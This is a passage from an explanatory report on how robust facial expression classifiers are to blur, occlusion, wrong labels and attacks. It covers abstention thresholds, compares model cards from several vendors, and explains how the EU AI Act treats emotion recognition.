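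Zhai and colleagues report that their method needs 6.9 billion operations per image, compared with 8.1 billion for POSTER++, but they count only the parts that they trained. The networks that find the landmarks and the face parts also have to run on every picture. They also acknowledge that poor pictures can mislead the face-part network, so a method designed for faces covered by hands may fail when the picture is also blurred.

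### Noisy images with wrong labels

Training sets contain poor pictures and wrong labels, and it is hard for a network to distinguish between them. When its prediction for a dark, blurred face differs from the label, the label may be wrong or the face may be hard to read. *D2SP* (2025), a method for video, separates noise caused by occlusion, dim light and blur from noise caused by annotators' mistakes, and handles each in its own stage. *D^3FER* (Tang, He and Jin), presented at a 2026 computer vision conference, combines the two tasks in one system for still pictures.

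The supplement to *D3FER* (2026) describes a system that trains two copies of a network, called Query and Key. The system shows them a lightly altered version of each picture, cropped by a few pixels or flipped, and a strongly altered version with two further random changes, such as rotation or inverted colours. For the first ten of 100 passes through the RAF-DB dataset, the networks learn from the labels as given. After that, the system uses a running record of recent confidence scores to set a threshold for deciding which labels look wrong, and it filters out or corrects those labels. The training also makes the features of faces with the same expression more alike and those of faces with different expressions less alike.

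Only the Query network learns directly from the errors. The Key network follows it slowly:

$$\theta_K \leftarrow m\,\theta_K + (1-m)\,\theta_Q$$

Here $\theta_K$ and $\theta_Q$ are the weights of the Key and Query networks. If $m$ were 0.99, the Key network would move 1% of the way towards the Query network at each step, so a batch of bad labels would hardly change it. Only the Key network runs after training, so the second network adds computation during training but doesn't slow down the finished classifier.

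Tang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on the main web datasets. To test resistance to wrong labels, they replaced up to 30% of the training labels with random wrong ones. Real mistakes are less random; AffectNet's annotators, for example, mixed up fear and surprise far more often than chance would produce. A network trained on such labels can learn the same confusion, and might then change a correct "fear" label to "surprise". A fairer test would add the mistakes that annotators make, in the same proportions.

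### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the standard defence against deliberate alteration. Before each update of the network, the program attacks its own training images, usually with several steps of PGD, and then trains on the altered versions with their original labels:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most within the budget $\varepsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the loss despite that change. Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. The finished classifier runs at its usual speed.

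Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a faint crease beside the eye changes the pixels there by six brightness steps, and the attacker may change any pixel by up to eight. The attack can erase the crease or draw one on a neutral face, so the training teaches the network to ignore it, even though it is useful evidence in an unaltered picture. If this reasoning is right, accuracy should fall more for subtle expressions than for broad smiles, and overall accuracy could hide the loss because web datasets contain so many broad smiles.

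Direct evidence about this cost for expression classifiers is thin. The method most similar to adversarial training in the expression literature has another purpose. *Point Adversarial Self Mining* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses an attack to find the single point in each training picture where a change would mislead the network most. The search maintains a group of candidate points, creates new ones by combining the positions of three old ones, and keeps whichever mislead the network more. The program then erases a square around the selected point and trains a new network on the erased pictures, with the old network as a guide. This can be repeated, with each new network guiding the next.

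A network trained this way has to use evidence from the rest of the face, as it would if a hand covered part of it. Liu and colleagues report accuracy as good as or better than that of more complicated designs, with no extra computing after training. But they were trying to raise accuracy on ordinary pictures. A network that can handle a missing square may still fail when every pixel changes slightly, so their method can't replace adversarial training or show its drawbacks.

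A convincing comparison would train POSTER++ with and without adversarial training, then report each version's clean accuracy by expression and its accuracy under several attacks and perturbation budgets.

### A classifier that predicts noise

The diffusion classifier built by Dong and colleagues resisted three standard attacks better than its rivals without any adversarial training. It also held up better under heavy noise. Its core is Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Such a program learns by adding random noise to pictures and predicting what it added. To classify a face, it goes through these steps:

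1. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, $x_0$.
2. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$, in an amount set by the noise level $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

   The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises from 1 to 1,000, so less and less of the face remains.

3. The network predicts the noise seven times, once for each label, with a description such as "A photo of a disgusted facial expression". The noise is the same each time.
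4. For each description $c$, the program measures how far the prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ was from the real noise:

$$d_c = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

5. The label with the smallest error wins. If the program uses several noise levels, it averages the errors first.

A correct description is meant to help the network separate the face from the noise. If the woman in the café is smiling, the network can use the word "happy" to look for raised lip corners and treat the rest of the pattern around her mouth as noise.

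Stable Diffusion can't classify expressions this way without further training. It labels only 26.34% of RAF-DB's test pictures correctly, fewer than a program that always answers "happy". Ordinary training on RAF-DB raises this to 83.67%. This training lowers the model's error in predicting the noise from the right description but does nothing to raise the error for wrong ones. For a surprised face, the model may therefore predict the noise almost as well from "fear" as from "surprise".

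Dong and colleagues require the wrong description's error to exceed the right one's by a minimum margin. Once it does, the picture adds nothing more to the loss. Simply rewarding a large gap makes training unstable, because both errors can grow without limit as long as the wrong one grows faster.

A fixed margin suits some pictures badly, because noise is harder to predict in some than in others. The adaptive margin is therefore a small share of the picture's own prediction error:

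$$L = \max\big(d_{\text{right}} - d_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\, d_0,\; 0\big)$$

The reference error $d_0$ comes from either the generic description "A photo of a facial expression" or the correct label. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.01. At that value, the wrong description's error must exceed $d_0$ by at least 0.0005 for an easy picture with a $d_0$ of 0.05, and by at least 0.002 for a hard picture with a $d_0$ of 0.20.

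On RAF-DB, accuracy reached 87.22% with a fixed margin, 89.08% with the generic text and 90.12% with the correct label. Using an empty description as the reference gave only 87.74%, so the choice of text accounts for much of the gain.

The adaptive margin also made the classifier faster. With ordinary training, it needed about 100 noise levels to do well and reached only 55.74% with one, but with the margin it reaches 89.18% with one. All times in the next table come from the same type of graphics card.

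| Classifier | Clean accuracy, per cent | Time per image, ms | Training, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | 92.21 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| APViT | 91.98 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| POSTER | 92.05 | 14.7 | 4.6 |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 89.18 | 29.5 | 8.6 |
| Diffusion, ten noise levels | 89.83 | 143.0 | 8.6 |

The classifier takes 29.5 milliseconds per image, so it can handle 34 frames a second, enough for ordinary video. The attack results come from this fast version, but the noise and blur results come from a version with 100 levels, so a buyer can't assume that the fast version is equally robust to noise. Extending the times in the table suggests that the 100-level version takes about 1.3 seconds per image. Dong and colleagues say it is nearly 100 times slower than one level, which would imply almost 3 seconds.

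Both versions are also less accurate on clean images. The fast version mislabels about 93 more of RAF-DB's 3,068 test pictures than POSTER++ does, and the 100-level version about 64 more. In a café with a good camera and steady light, the conventional classifier is both faster and more accurate.

The models rank differently on pictures from other collections. Dong and colleagues trained every model on RAF-DB and tested it on SFEW's film stills and on FERPlus. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

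| Classifier | FERPlus | SFEW |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, adaptive margin, label text | 78.35 | 52.06 |
| Diffusion, adaptive margin, generic text | 77.13 | 51.72 |
| APViT | 72.71 | 51.83 |
| POSTER++ | 66.50 | 48.85 |
| Diffusion, ordinary training | 64.99 | 48.17 |
| POSTER | 63.52 | 44.95 |

The diffusion classifier's lead over APViT is roughly 200 pictures on FERPlus and a single picture on SFEW. Dong and colleagues argue that generative models rely less on shortcuts because they have to account for the whole image. These results give that argument limited support, since the diffusion classifier did worse than APViT on both sets with ordinary training and overtook it only when trained with the margin.

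One advantage does come from the diffusion classifier's design, which lets it test any description, whereas a conventional classifier can output only the labels it was trained on. After training on the seven basic labels alone, it correctly identified 53.91% of pictures with compound expressions, such as "happy surprise", when choosing among eleven of them.

### Checking the picture first

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and filter out poor-quality images before they reach it, as face-identification systems already do. Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)*, surveyed such quality checks for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, with European border control in mind. Many of the criteria suit expression classifiers equally well, including sharpness, compression, lighting, head angle and the distance between the eyes. Others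 require a neutral expression and a closed mouth, so a check taken unchanged from border control would reject a laughing face.

Detecting a face is a poor test of landmark quality. In an experiment reported in *emg2face* (2026), one participant wore a sleep mask over the eyes and forehead. MediaPipe, a widely used face tracker, still reported a face in 99% of frames and placed eyes and brows on the mask. The tracked eyelids never blinked. When the participant raised their eyebrows, the tracked brows rose by 1.0 millimetre, compared with 2.3 without the mask. An expression classifier that used those landmarks would have received a calm upper face that the tracker had generated without seeing the real one.

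A better check would establish which parts of the face are visible. *OccFace* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that places 100 landmarks and estimates whether each is visible. A developer could use these estimates to set different rules for different labels. When the nose and mouth are hidden, the software might still accept "anger", which shows in the brows, but reject "disgust", which hardly shows above a mask, and flag "neutral" as doubtful. Nobody seems to have tested such rules on an expression classifier yet.

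Quality checks reject some people more often than others. In the SynPAIN test, FaceReader failed on Black faces far more often than on white ones. Software that did this would give a misleading picture of a mixed crowd even if every label it produced were correct. Rejection rates therefore need to be broken down by group, just as error rates do.

### Refusing to answer

Even a sharp, uncovered face can be ambiguous, so the developer can have the software withhold any label whose confidence falls below a set threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the two standard measures for this approach: coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, and risk, the average error among those answers. Raising the threshold normally lowers risk, but it also lowers coverage.

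Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 faces as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Confidence | Faces | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 600 | 576 | 24 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Below 0.5 | 80 | 32 | 48 |

The developer can then compare thresholds.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Faces answered | Wrong answers | Risk | Correct answers withheld |
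|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 160 | 16.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 920 | 112 | 12.2% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 64 | 8.0% | 104 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 264 |

At low thresholds, refusing to answer removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 removes 48 wrong answers and 32 correct ones. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 loses four correct answers for every mistake avoided, removing 160 correct answers and 40 wrong ones.

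Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm that a wrong label does. *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans* (2021) states the rule for a classifier whose confidence is accurate. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs $c$, the software should refuse whenever

$$\max_k p_k \le 1 - c$$

For a photo album that sorts pictures by smile, a refusal might be half as bad as a mistake, so the threshold would be 0.5. If a refusal were only a tenth as bad, the threshold would rise to 0.9.

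The rule depends on the confidence scores, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that much research on refusal either assumes the score is useful or focuses on improving it. Damaged pictures undermine that assumption, since accuracy at the highest severity in Inoshita and Ueno's test was far below average confidence. If a dirty lens reduced the accuracy of the 600 most confident answers from 96% to 70% without changing their scores, the strictest threshold in the example would let through 180 mistakes instead of 24. The developer should therefore choose the threshold using pictures from the camera in use, including degraded ones. Even then, good calibration across all pictures doesn't guarantee good calibration among the accepted ones, according to work cited in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026).

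A confidence threshold can also exclude some expressions more often than others. Classifiers tend to give lower confidence scores to fear than to happiness, so a high threshold may remove most fearful faces and keep nearly all the smiles. A shop that counted only the accepted labels would then overestimate how happy its customers looked.

### What to do with the faces that are left

According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a withheld case can be sent to a human expert, a more powerful model or further data collection. For video, collecting more data is often the easiest option. A hand that covers the mouth usually moves within a second or two, and a later frame then shows the real mouth, whereas a reconstruction could be wrong.

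A more powerful model makes sense if only a few pictures need it. If POSTER++ labelled every face and passed the least certain 20% to the diffusion classifier with ten noise levels, the average time would be about 34 milliseconds per image, compared with 143 if the diffusion classifier labelled every face. This fails when POSTER++ is confidently wrong, because those pictures never reach the diffusion classifier.

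Human review can reduce errors, but it takes time and reviewers also make mistakes. At ten seconds per face, the 200 faces withheld at a threshold of 0.7 would take 33 minutes. If reviewers labelled 70% of them correctly, they would make 60 mistakes, and the total for all 1,000 faces would fall from 160 to 124. But 70% may be optimistic for faces that are difficult to classify, because AffectNet's trained annotators often disagreed.

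Reviewers help most when they have information the classifier lacked, such as the preceding minute of video. They should also choose a label before seeing the classifier's, as AffectNet's second annotators did, or they may just approve it.

### Why a faked smile still gets through

These remedies all make the label match the visible expression better, but that expression may not show what the person feels. Suppose the woman in the café is upset and smiles so that her friend won't notice. Her picture is sharp and nothing covers her mouth, so it passes the quality check. The classifier labels it "happy" with high confidence, so it isn't sent to a reviewer, who would have chosen the same label.

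More training of the same kind wouldn't help a classifier tell faked smiles from real ones. Annotators label a smile "happy" whether or not the person means it, so the training data don't record the difference, and the network learns to ignore any slight visible differences between the two. Augmentation and adversarial training could even make it less sensitive to them, since both teach it to give the same answer despite small changes in the picture.

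Studying the difference between felt and displayed emotion requires data that labels both. *Dual Stream Independence Decoupling for True Emotion Recognition under Masked Expressions* (2026) describes a collection in which people watched videos chosen to produce one emotion and then copied a different expression from a picture. Each recording has one label for the emotion the video was meant to produce and another for the expression on the face. A model trained on both labels can try to separate the two, but it faces the same problems as other detectors of faked expressions, and the first label still assumes that the video produced the intended emotion. RAF-DB and AffectNet label only the face, so even a classifier that matched every label would call the smiling but upset woman "happy".

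## How do developers state when a classifier should not be used?

The café would not learn from any of those remedies that the woman its software labelled "happy" was upset. The developer has to explain what the label means, preferably in a document the café can read before buying the software. The developer can also use that document to state how much blur the classifier tolerates and whether it works on people in masks, which few buyers could test themselves.

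### The first model card

Developers usually put such warnings in a model card, a short document that gives a model's purpose, test results, limits and unsuitable uses. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every released model to come with one or two pages similar to the datasheets that show how an electronic component performs under different test conditions. One of the template's nine parts covers intended use and also lists uses that are out of scope, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys.

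Their first example was a card for a smile classifier meant for tasks such as finding smiling photographs or describing pictures to blind people. The card calls it "Not suitable for emotion detection or determining affect" (in psychology, affect means feelings and moods). The stated reason is that annotators had judged how the smiles looked, not what the people felt.

The card breaks down errors by age and gender. When the classifier labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. The team concluded that the classifier might be unsuitable for a varied audience and would work best where finding smiles matters more than confirming their absence, as in picking out "fun moments" from an album.

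The card is less helpful about image quality. It lists lighting, humidity, camera type and lens type as factors that could affect the results, but it doesn't report their effects because the test photographs came without that information.

### What a useful statement contains

A buyer needs input limits that are easy to check. Mitchell and colleagues give the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of one. A developer of a facial expression classifier could state the minimum number of pixels required between the eyes.

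The buyer also needs results for each condition, to see how much accuracy would fall if a limit were ignored. "Accuracy falls in poor light" could mean a loss of two percentage points or forty.

Developers can also list foreseeable misuses. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes out-of-scope uses as those closely related to the intended use or easily confused with it. For an expression classifier, these include judging someone's mood, honesty or suitability for a job. With the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers should also suggest a more suitable model for such uses where one exists, though there may be none for reading feelings from a face.

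Finally, the document should explain what the classifier's output does not mean. One sentence about who labelled the training pictures and what they could see is often enough. A developer who has kept a record of failures will already have most of this material.

### Seven documents compared

The chip maker NVIDIA offers a classifier that chooses among six labels, including "squint" and "scream". According to NVIDIA's *EmotionNet* card, the network's input is the positions of 68 facial landmarks rather than a picture. Any error in placing the landmarks therefore affects the label directly. NVIDIA warns that results are poor when the landmarks are unstable, which generally happens when something covers the face, but it doesn't give a figure.

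The EmotionNet card also contradicts itself. Its stated primary use is "to detect human emotion" in photos and videos, but a later paragraph warns that the model can't detect spontaneous emotions because the people in its training pictures were posing. Together, these statements limit the model's use to posed expressions.

NVIDIA reports results for each label. Its model found 99% of screams but only 65% of squints. The 71,020 test pictures came from the same collection of 337 people as the training pictures, and NVIDIA doesn't state whether anyone appears in both sets. If so, accuracy could be lower on people who weren't in the training pictures.

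A developer may never see these warnings, because a separate page in the toolkit's manual, NVIDIA's *Emotion Classification*, repeats the purpose but leaves out both limits and refers readers to the card. It also says the training reduces errors in the "point of regards", meaning where a person is looking, which seems to be left over from the neighbouring page on gaze estimation.

Tiwari's 2026 *Model Card for Emotion Detection CNN*, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, has the longest list of unsuitable uses of any document compared here. Tiwari rules out medical, legal, hiring and policing decisions, monitoring people without their consent, and determining someone's true emotional state. Tiwari also warns of low accuracy with blur, poor lighting, covered faces, extreme angles and low resolution. But the card contains no test results, and the space for the dataset's name still reads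 "Add exact dataset name here".

Tiwari's card also has a more serious gap. The model file doesn't record the order of the seven labels, so Tiwari tells users to check the order against the original training script, but the card doesn't link to it. With the wrong order, software could display "angry" for every face the network scores as happy, even in perfect pictures.

The other card, trpakov's *Vision Transformer (ViT) for Facial Expression Recognition Model Card*, reports 71.16% accuracy on the FER-2013 test set. It lists two limitations that would apply to almost any model: the training data may be biased, and performance on new data depends on how varied the training data were. It doesn't mention blur or covered faces, or warn that an expression may not match what the person feels.

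Google's *Face Detection* card has the most precise limits, although the model only finds faces and doesn't label expressions. Google warns that the model may miss a face with fewer than 10 pixels between the pupils, or one that fills more than 90% of the picture's height or width. It may also miss faces turned more than 90 degrees to the side, or tilted or rolled more than 45 degrees. Google gives only general warnings about blur, poor lighting and covered faces.

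The card also reports recall, the share of faces that the model finds, by face size, orientation and degree of occlusion. In one chart, recall ranges from 0.91 to 0.94 across face sizes, and Google says it varies "significantly". Elsewhere Google calls gaps of under three points between groups of people "relatively small", so buyers are better off comparing the numbers than Google's descriptions of them.

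Google's size limit for its face detector, 10 pixels between the pupils, would be too low for an expression classifier. An adult face at that limit is roughly 22 pixels wide. When Fromberg and colleagues shrank RAF-DB's pictures to 32 pixels, their classifier lost about nine points of accuracy.

Hume AI sells software that scores 48 expressions. According to its *Facial expression* documentation, the software by default ignores faces smaller than 60 pixels or detected with a confidence below 0.99. These cut-offs apply even if customers don't read the documentation, but customers can change them, and the page gives no accuracy figure for a 60-pixel face. Hume AI explains that a score reflects the degree to which a human rater would identify the expression. This description is sound, but customers could easily forget it when the labels include "guilt" and "nostalgia".

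Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives the most direct warning about inferring feelings. Its *Emotion* page states that the output is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state", and gives the example of someone who pretends to look sad. But two of the labels, "calm" and "confused", describe a state of mind more than a facial movement. AWS also forbids customers to use the output in ways that break the EU's AI Act.

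The table covers only the seven documents named here, and some of the companies may give further advice elsewhere.

| Document | Blur and lighting | Covered faces | Face size and angle | Expression or feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, smile classifier | Lighting named but not tested | Nothing | Nothing | Clear warning |
| NVIDIA, EmotionNet | Nothing | General warning | Nothing | Warning about spontaneous emotions, but purpose is to "detect human emotion" |
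| Tiwari | General warning | General warning | General warning | Clear warning |
| trpakov | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google, face detection | General warning | General warning, with recall by degree of occlusion | Numerical limits, with recall by size and orientation | Does not label expressions |
| Hume AI | Nothing | Nothing | Default minimum of 60 pixels; nothing on angle | Explains that scores reflect human raters |
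| AWS | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Clear warning |

None of the seven documents gives a measured threshold for blur. The five that describe expression classifiers available to developers also don't report accuracy on covered faces.

### A system that "works with masks"

Sales claims can be much bolder than model cards. The Texas company Zenus uses cameras to measure "happiness" and "engagement" in crowds at trade shows. In Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, its chief executive, Panos Moutafis, claims that the system works on people wearing masks, "with no lighting", and outdoors on people in hats and sunglasses.

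The article reports that Zenus checked the system in various ways, including live tests in which people said how they felt when the camera took their picture. Self-reports are better evidence for a claim about feelings than annotators' labels. But the article doesn't give an accuracy figure for any of these conditions or the number of people tested.

"Works" may mean only that the software still returns a label. An ordinary camera records nothing in complete darkness, so Moutafis may have meant a dim room or an infrared camera. In an experiment that Castellano and colleagues cite, artificial masks nearly halved a classifier's accuracy. Zenus's system may do better, but the company would have to publish results for the same people with and without masks to show this.

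Barrett told the magazine that such software is more accurate for crowds than for individuals. Averaging cancels out random errors, but masks can push many errors in the same direction. Suppose 500 people in a crowd are smiling, and the software recognises 90% of uncovered smiles and 60% of masked ones. It would count 450 smiles if nobody wore a mask and 300 if everyone did. A larger crowd would not correct this undercount, and the organiser might conclude that people had enjoyed the event less.

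### From a blur test to an instruction

A developer can use a measured loss of accuracy to write an instruction that a café could follow. In Dong and colleagues' test, for example, blur reduced POSTER++'s accuracy on RAF-DB from 92.21% to 90.35% at level 2 and to 81.06% at level 5.

1. Decide how many errors are acceptable. Suppose the café needs at least 85% of labels to match those of annotators.
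2. Find the strongest tested blur that meets this requirement. Level 2 does and level 5 doesn't. A straight line between the two results would put the limit at a blur of about 3.7 pixels, but nobody tested that level, so it is safer to set the limit at level 2. With 3,068 pictures, the 95% confidence interval there runs from about 89.3% to 91.4%, comfortably above the requirement.
3. State the size of the picture. Two pixels of blur matter much more on a small face than on a large one. Assume that the team blurred crops 256 pixels wide, in which case the limit is about 0.8% of the crop's width.
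4. Give the café a way to measure blur. In a blurred picture, the edge between a black area and a white one becomes a gradual ramp. For Gaussian blur with a spread of $\sigma$, the distance over which brightness rises from 10% to 90% of the way is

$$w = 2 \times 1.28\,\sigma \approx 2.56\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma = 2$, the ramp from black to white is about 5 pixels wide. To measure it, someone can hold a printed black-and-white card beside their cheek, let the software crop and resize the picture as usual, and count the pixels across the ramp. The limit is conservative because the card shows all the blur from the café's camera, whereas the test added 2 pixels of blur to photographs that already had some.

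The instruction could then read:

> This classifier is suitable only for faces that are in focus. In the 256-pixel crop, a sharp black-and-white edge should take no more than 5 pixels to change from dark to light. In our test on 3,068 web photographs, the classifier made about 78 errors per 1,000 faces without added blur, 97 at this limit and 189 at the next blur level. Beyond the limit, the output should be "no result". We have not tested motion blur, or blur combined with noise or masks. The label describes the visible expression and should not be used to judge what a person feels or whether they are sincere.

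A full version would also give the errors for each label, and the café should still check a sample of its own pictures.

The limit applies only to POSTER++. APViT is almost equally accurate on undamaged pictures but would already fail the café's requirement at this blur level.

### Guidelines for the whole application

The same classifier can sort holiday photographs or screen job applicants, so some advice has to address the application instead of the model. In *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues propose twelve guidelines in four groups: communication, consent, calibration and contingency. They use "calibration" to mean fitting a system to its users and setting, not matching its confidence to its accuracy.

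Several of the guidelines directly concern robustness. Developers should explain which people and activities the system supports, use representative training data, and break down results by demographic group. The twelfth guideline goes further than a warning by calling for a system that can itself detect when its input, such as a blurred picture, differs from the training data in ways that may impair its performance.

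Hernandez and colleagues also recommend using labels that describe what is visible. A car could report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness", and a photo library could use "downturned mouth" instead of "sad person". If the café's software reported "smile" instead of "happy", the manager would be less likely to mistake the results for a customer survey.

Some of the guidelines are hard to follow. For example, people should be able to refuse without losing important opportunities, but Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of power in hiring makes this difficult to guarantee. They don't set numerical limits or test whether following the guidelines reduces harm.

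Seven of the nine authors worked at Microsoft, which later announced, in June 2022, that it would withdraw emotion inference from its Azure Face service. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of generalising such inferences across uses, regions and groups of people, and concerns about privacy. *Face Emotion Detection*, a demonstration page from the British education technology body Jisc, gives the removal date as the end of June 2023. Better performance on blurred or covered faces would not have resolved Microsoft's concerns about the feature's scientific basis or its effect on privacy.

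### What the EU AI Act covers

Some of this advice is becoming law in the European Union. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) has rules for "emotion recognition systems". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) quote the definition of such a system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data, which can include images of their faces.

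The Act distinguishes expressions from feelings, much as a good model card does. Recital 18, one of its explanatory paragraphs, excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions such as a smile or a frown, unless someone uses them to identify or infer emotions. (The German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces the text.) An app that finds smiling photographs would therefore fall outside the definition, unless it used the smiles to measure customers' happiness. A disclaimer that "happy" describes only the face may not help a company that sells the output as a measure of satisfaction.

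Recital 18 also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition, but a detector of faked pain might fall within it if the system infers an intention to deceive.

The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists two exceptions, for medical and safety reasons. Recital 44, which DATUREX reproduces, justifies the ban by citing the imbalance of power at work and in education and the intrusiveness of the technology. For example, a café could not use the software to check whether its waiters were cheerful. If a camera aimed at customers also analysed the waiters, the ban would probably apply to the analysis of the waiters.

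The scope of the ban is less certain. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the definition covers emotions and intentions, while the ban mentions only emotions. But *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of a banned practice, and attention is not obviously an emotion.

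Outside these two settings, emotion recognition is legal in principle, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and to resist errors, faults and attacks such as adversarial examples. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use that state the tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce it, and the risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow them. The instructions resemble a model card with legal force, although neither Article 13 nor Article 15 sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum level of blur.

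That organisation must also tell people that the system is operating, by the time they are first exposed to it. The European Commission says this duty covers children as well as adults, and recordings analysed later as well as live video. A notice at the café's door could be enough. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the café uses the system, though data protection law requires that information. A notice doesn't make an illegal use lawful. The duty doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

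### Which duties apply in December 2026?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months. The stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Duty | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
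| Notice to people exposed to the system | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | No |
| Instructions for use, and the duty to follow them | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | No |

The Act requires a café to tell customers that it analyses their emotions, but does not yet require the developer to tell the café how often the analysis is wrong.

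A company that sells the first unit of a system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage improvements, because a major redesign to cope better with masks might bring an old product under the new rules.

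Standards are meant to turn words such as "robust" into tests that a company can carry out. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the European AI standards is continuing despite the postponement. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 already describes mathematical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in general, but no standard seems to specify how much blur or occlusion an expression classifier must withstand. The 2026 amendment gives emotion recognition its own category, so the organisations that will check whether high-risk systems comply can apply for approval to assess emotion recognition systems specifically.

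### Do buyers act on the documents?

There is little direct evidence that model cards change what buyers do. Mitchell and colleagues left how people interpret and use the cards to future research. Researchers could test this by offering buyers the same classifier with a numerical limit, a general warning or no warning, and comparing the uses they choose.

Documents may not be enough. Hernandez and colleagues found that most commercial emotion recognition services did not describe their limitations or disclose their training data. They also point out that the experts who develop the technology rarely control how other companies use it. A warning may reach the programmer who installs the classifier but not the manager who reads its results.

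Buyers may also trust their own experience more than a developer's warnings. Mark Gray, then a vice president at the technology company Airtame, told Scientific American that software used to rank job candidates from video interviews worked. He shared a chart in which the performance of several recent sales hires matched their personality scores. This is one person's account, and the chart covered only a few hires, so it can't show how the rejected candidates would have performed.

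A document's reliability also depends on who writes it. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that model cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits. Scientific American reports that the interview company HireVue hired an outside auditor to check for bias, but adds that this is rare.

Measures are more likely to work if they don't depend on customers reading the instructions. Hume AI's software skips small faces unless a customer changes the setting, and Microsoft has removed a feature entirely, so its customers can't misuse it. From December 2027, Article 26 should also give organisations in the EU a legal reason to read the instructions.

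### General warnings or fixed limits?

Developers have good reasons to prefer a general warning to a fixed limit. A limit holds only for the model and pictures they tested, and it can become outdated when they update the model. Faults combine, so a picture just within the limits for both blur and noise might still get the wrong label. Buyers could treat the limit as a guarantee. Developers seldom know how many errors a buyer can accept, and 85% accuracy may be fine for a photo album but not for a driver-monitoring system. Testing takes time, which matters to somebody sharing a free model.

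These are good arguments against a single pass mark, but they don't justify withholding measurements. A developer can publish the error rate at several levels of blur, describe the test and let each buyer choose a limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that digital model cards include a slider showing how results change with the decision threshold, and a similar slider would work for blur. General warnings are still useful for conditions that nobody has tested.

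Published error rates also let a buyer check the developer's work. If the card lists 97 errors per 1,000 faces at a certain level of blur and the café finds 200, the café can ask the developer to explain the difference. A general warning that blurry faces may reduce accuracy would give the café no figure to compare with its own.
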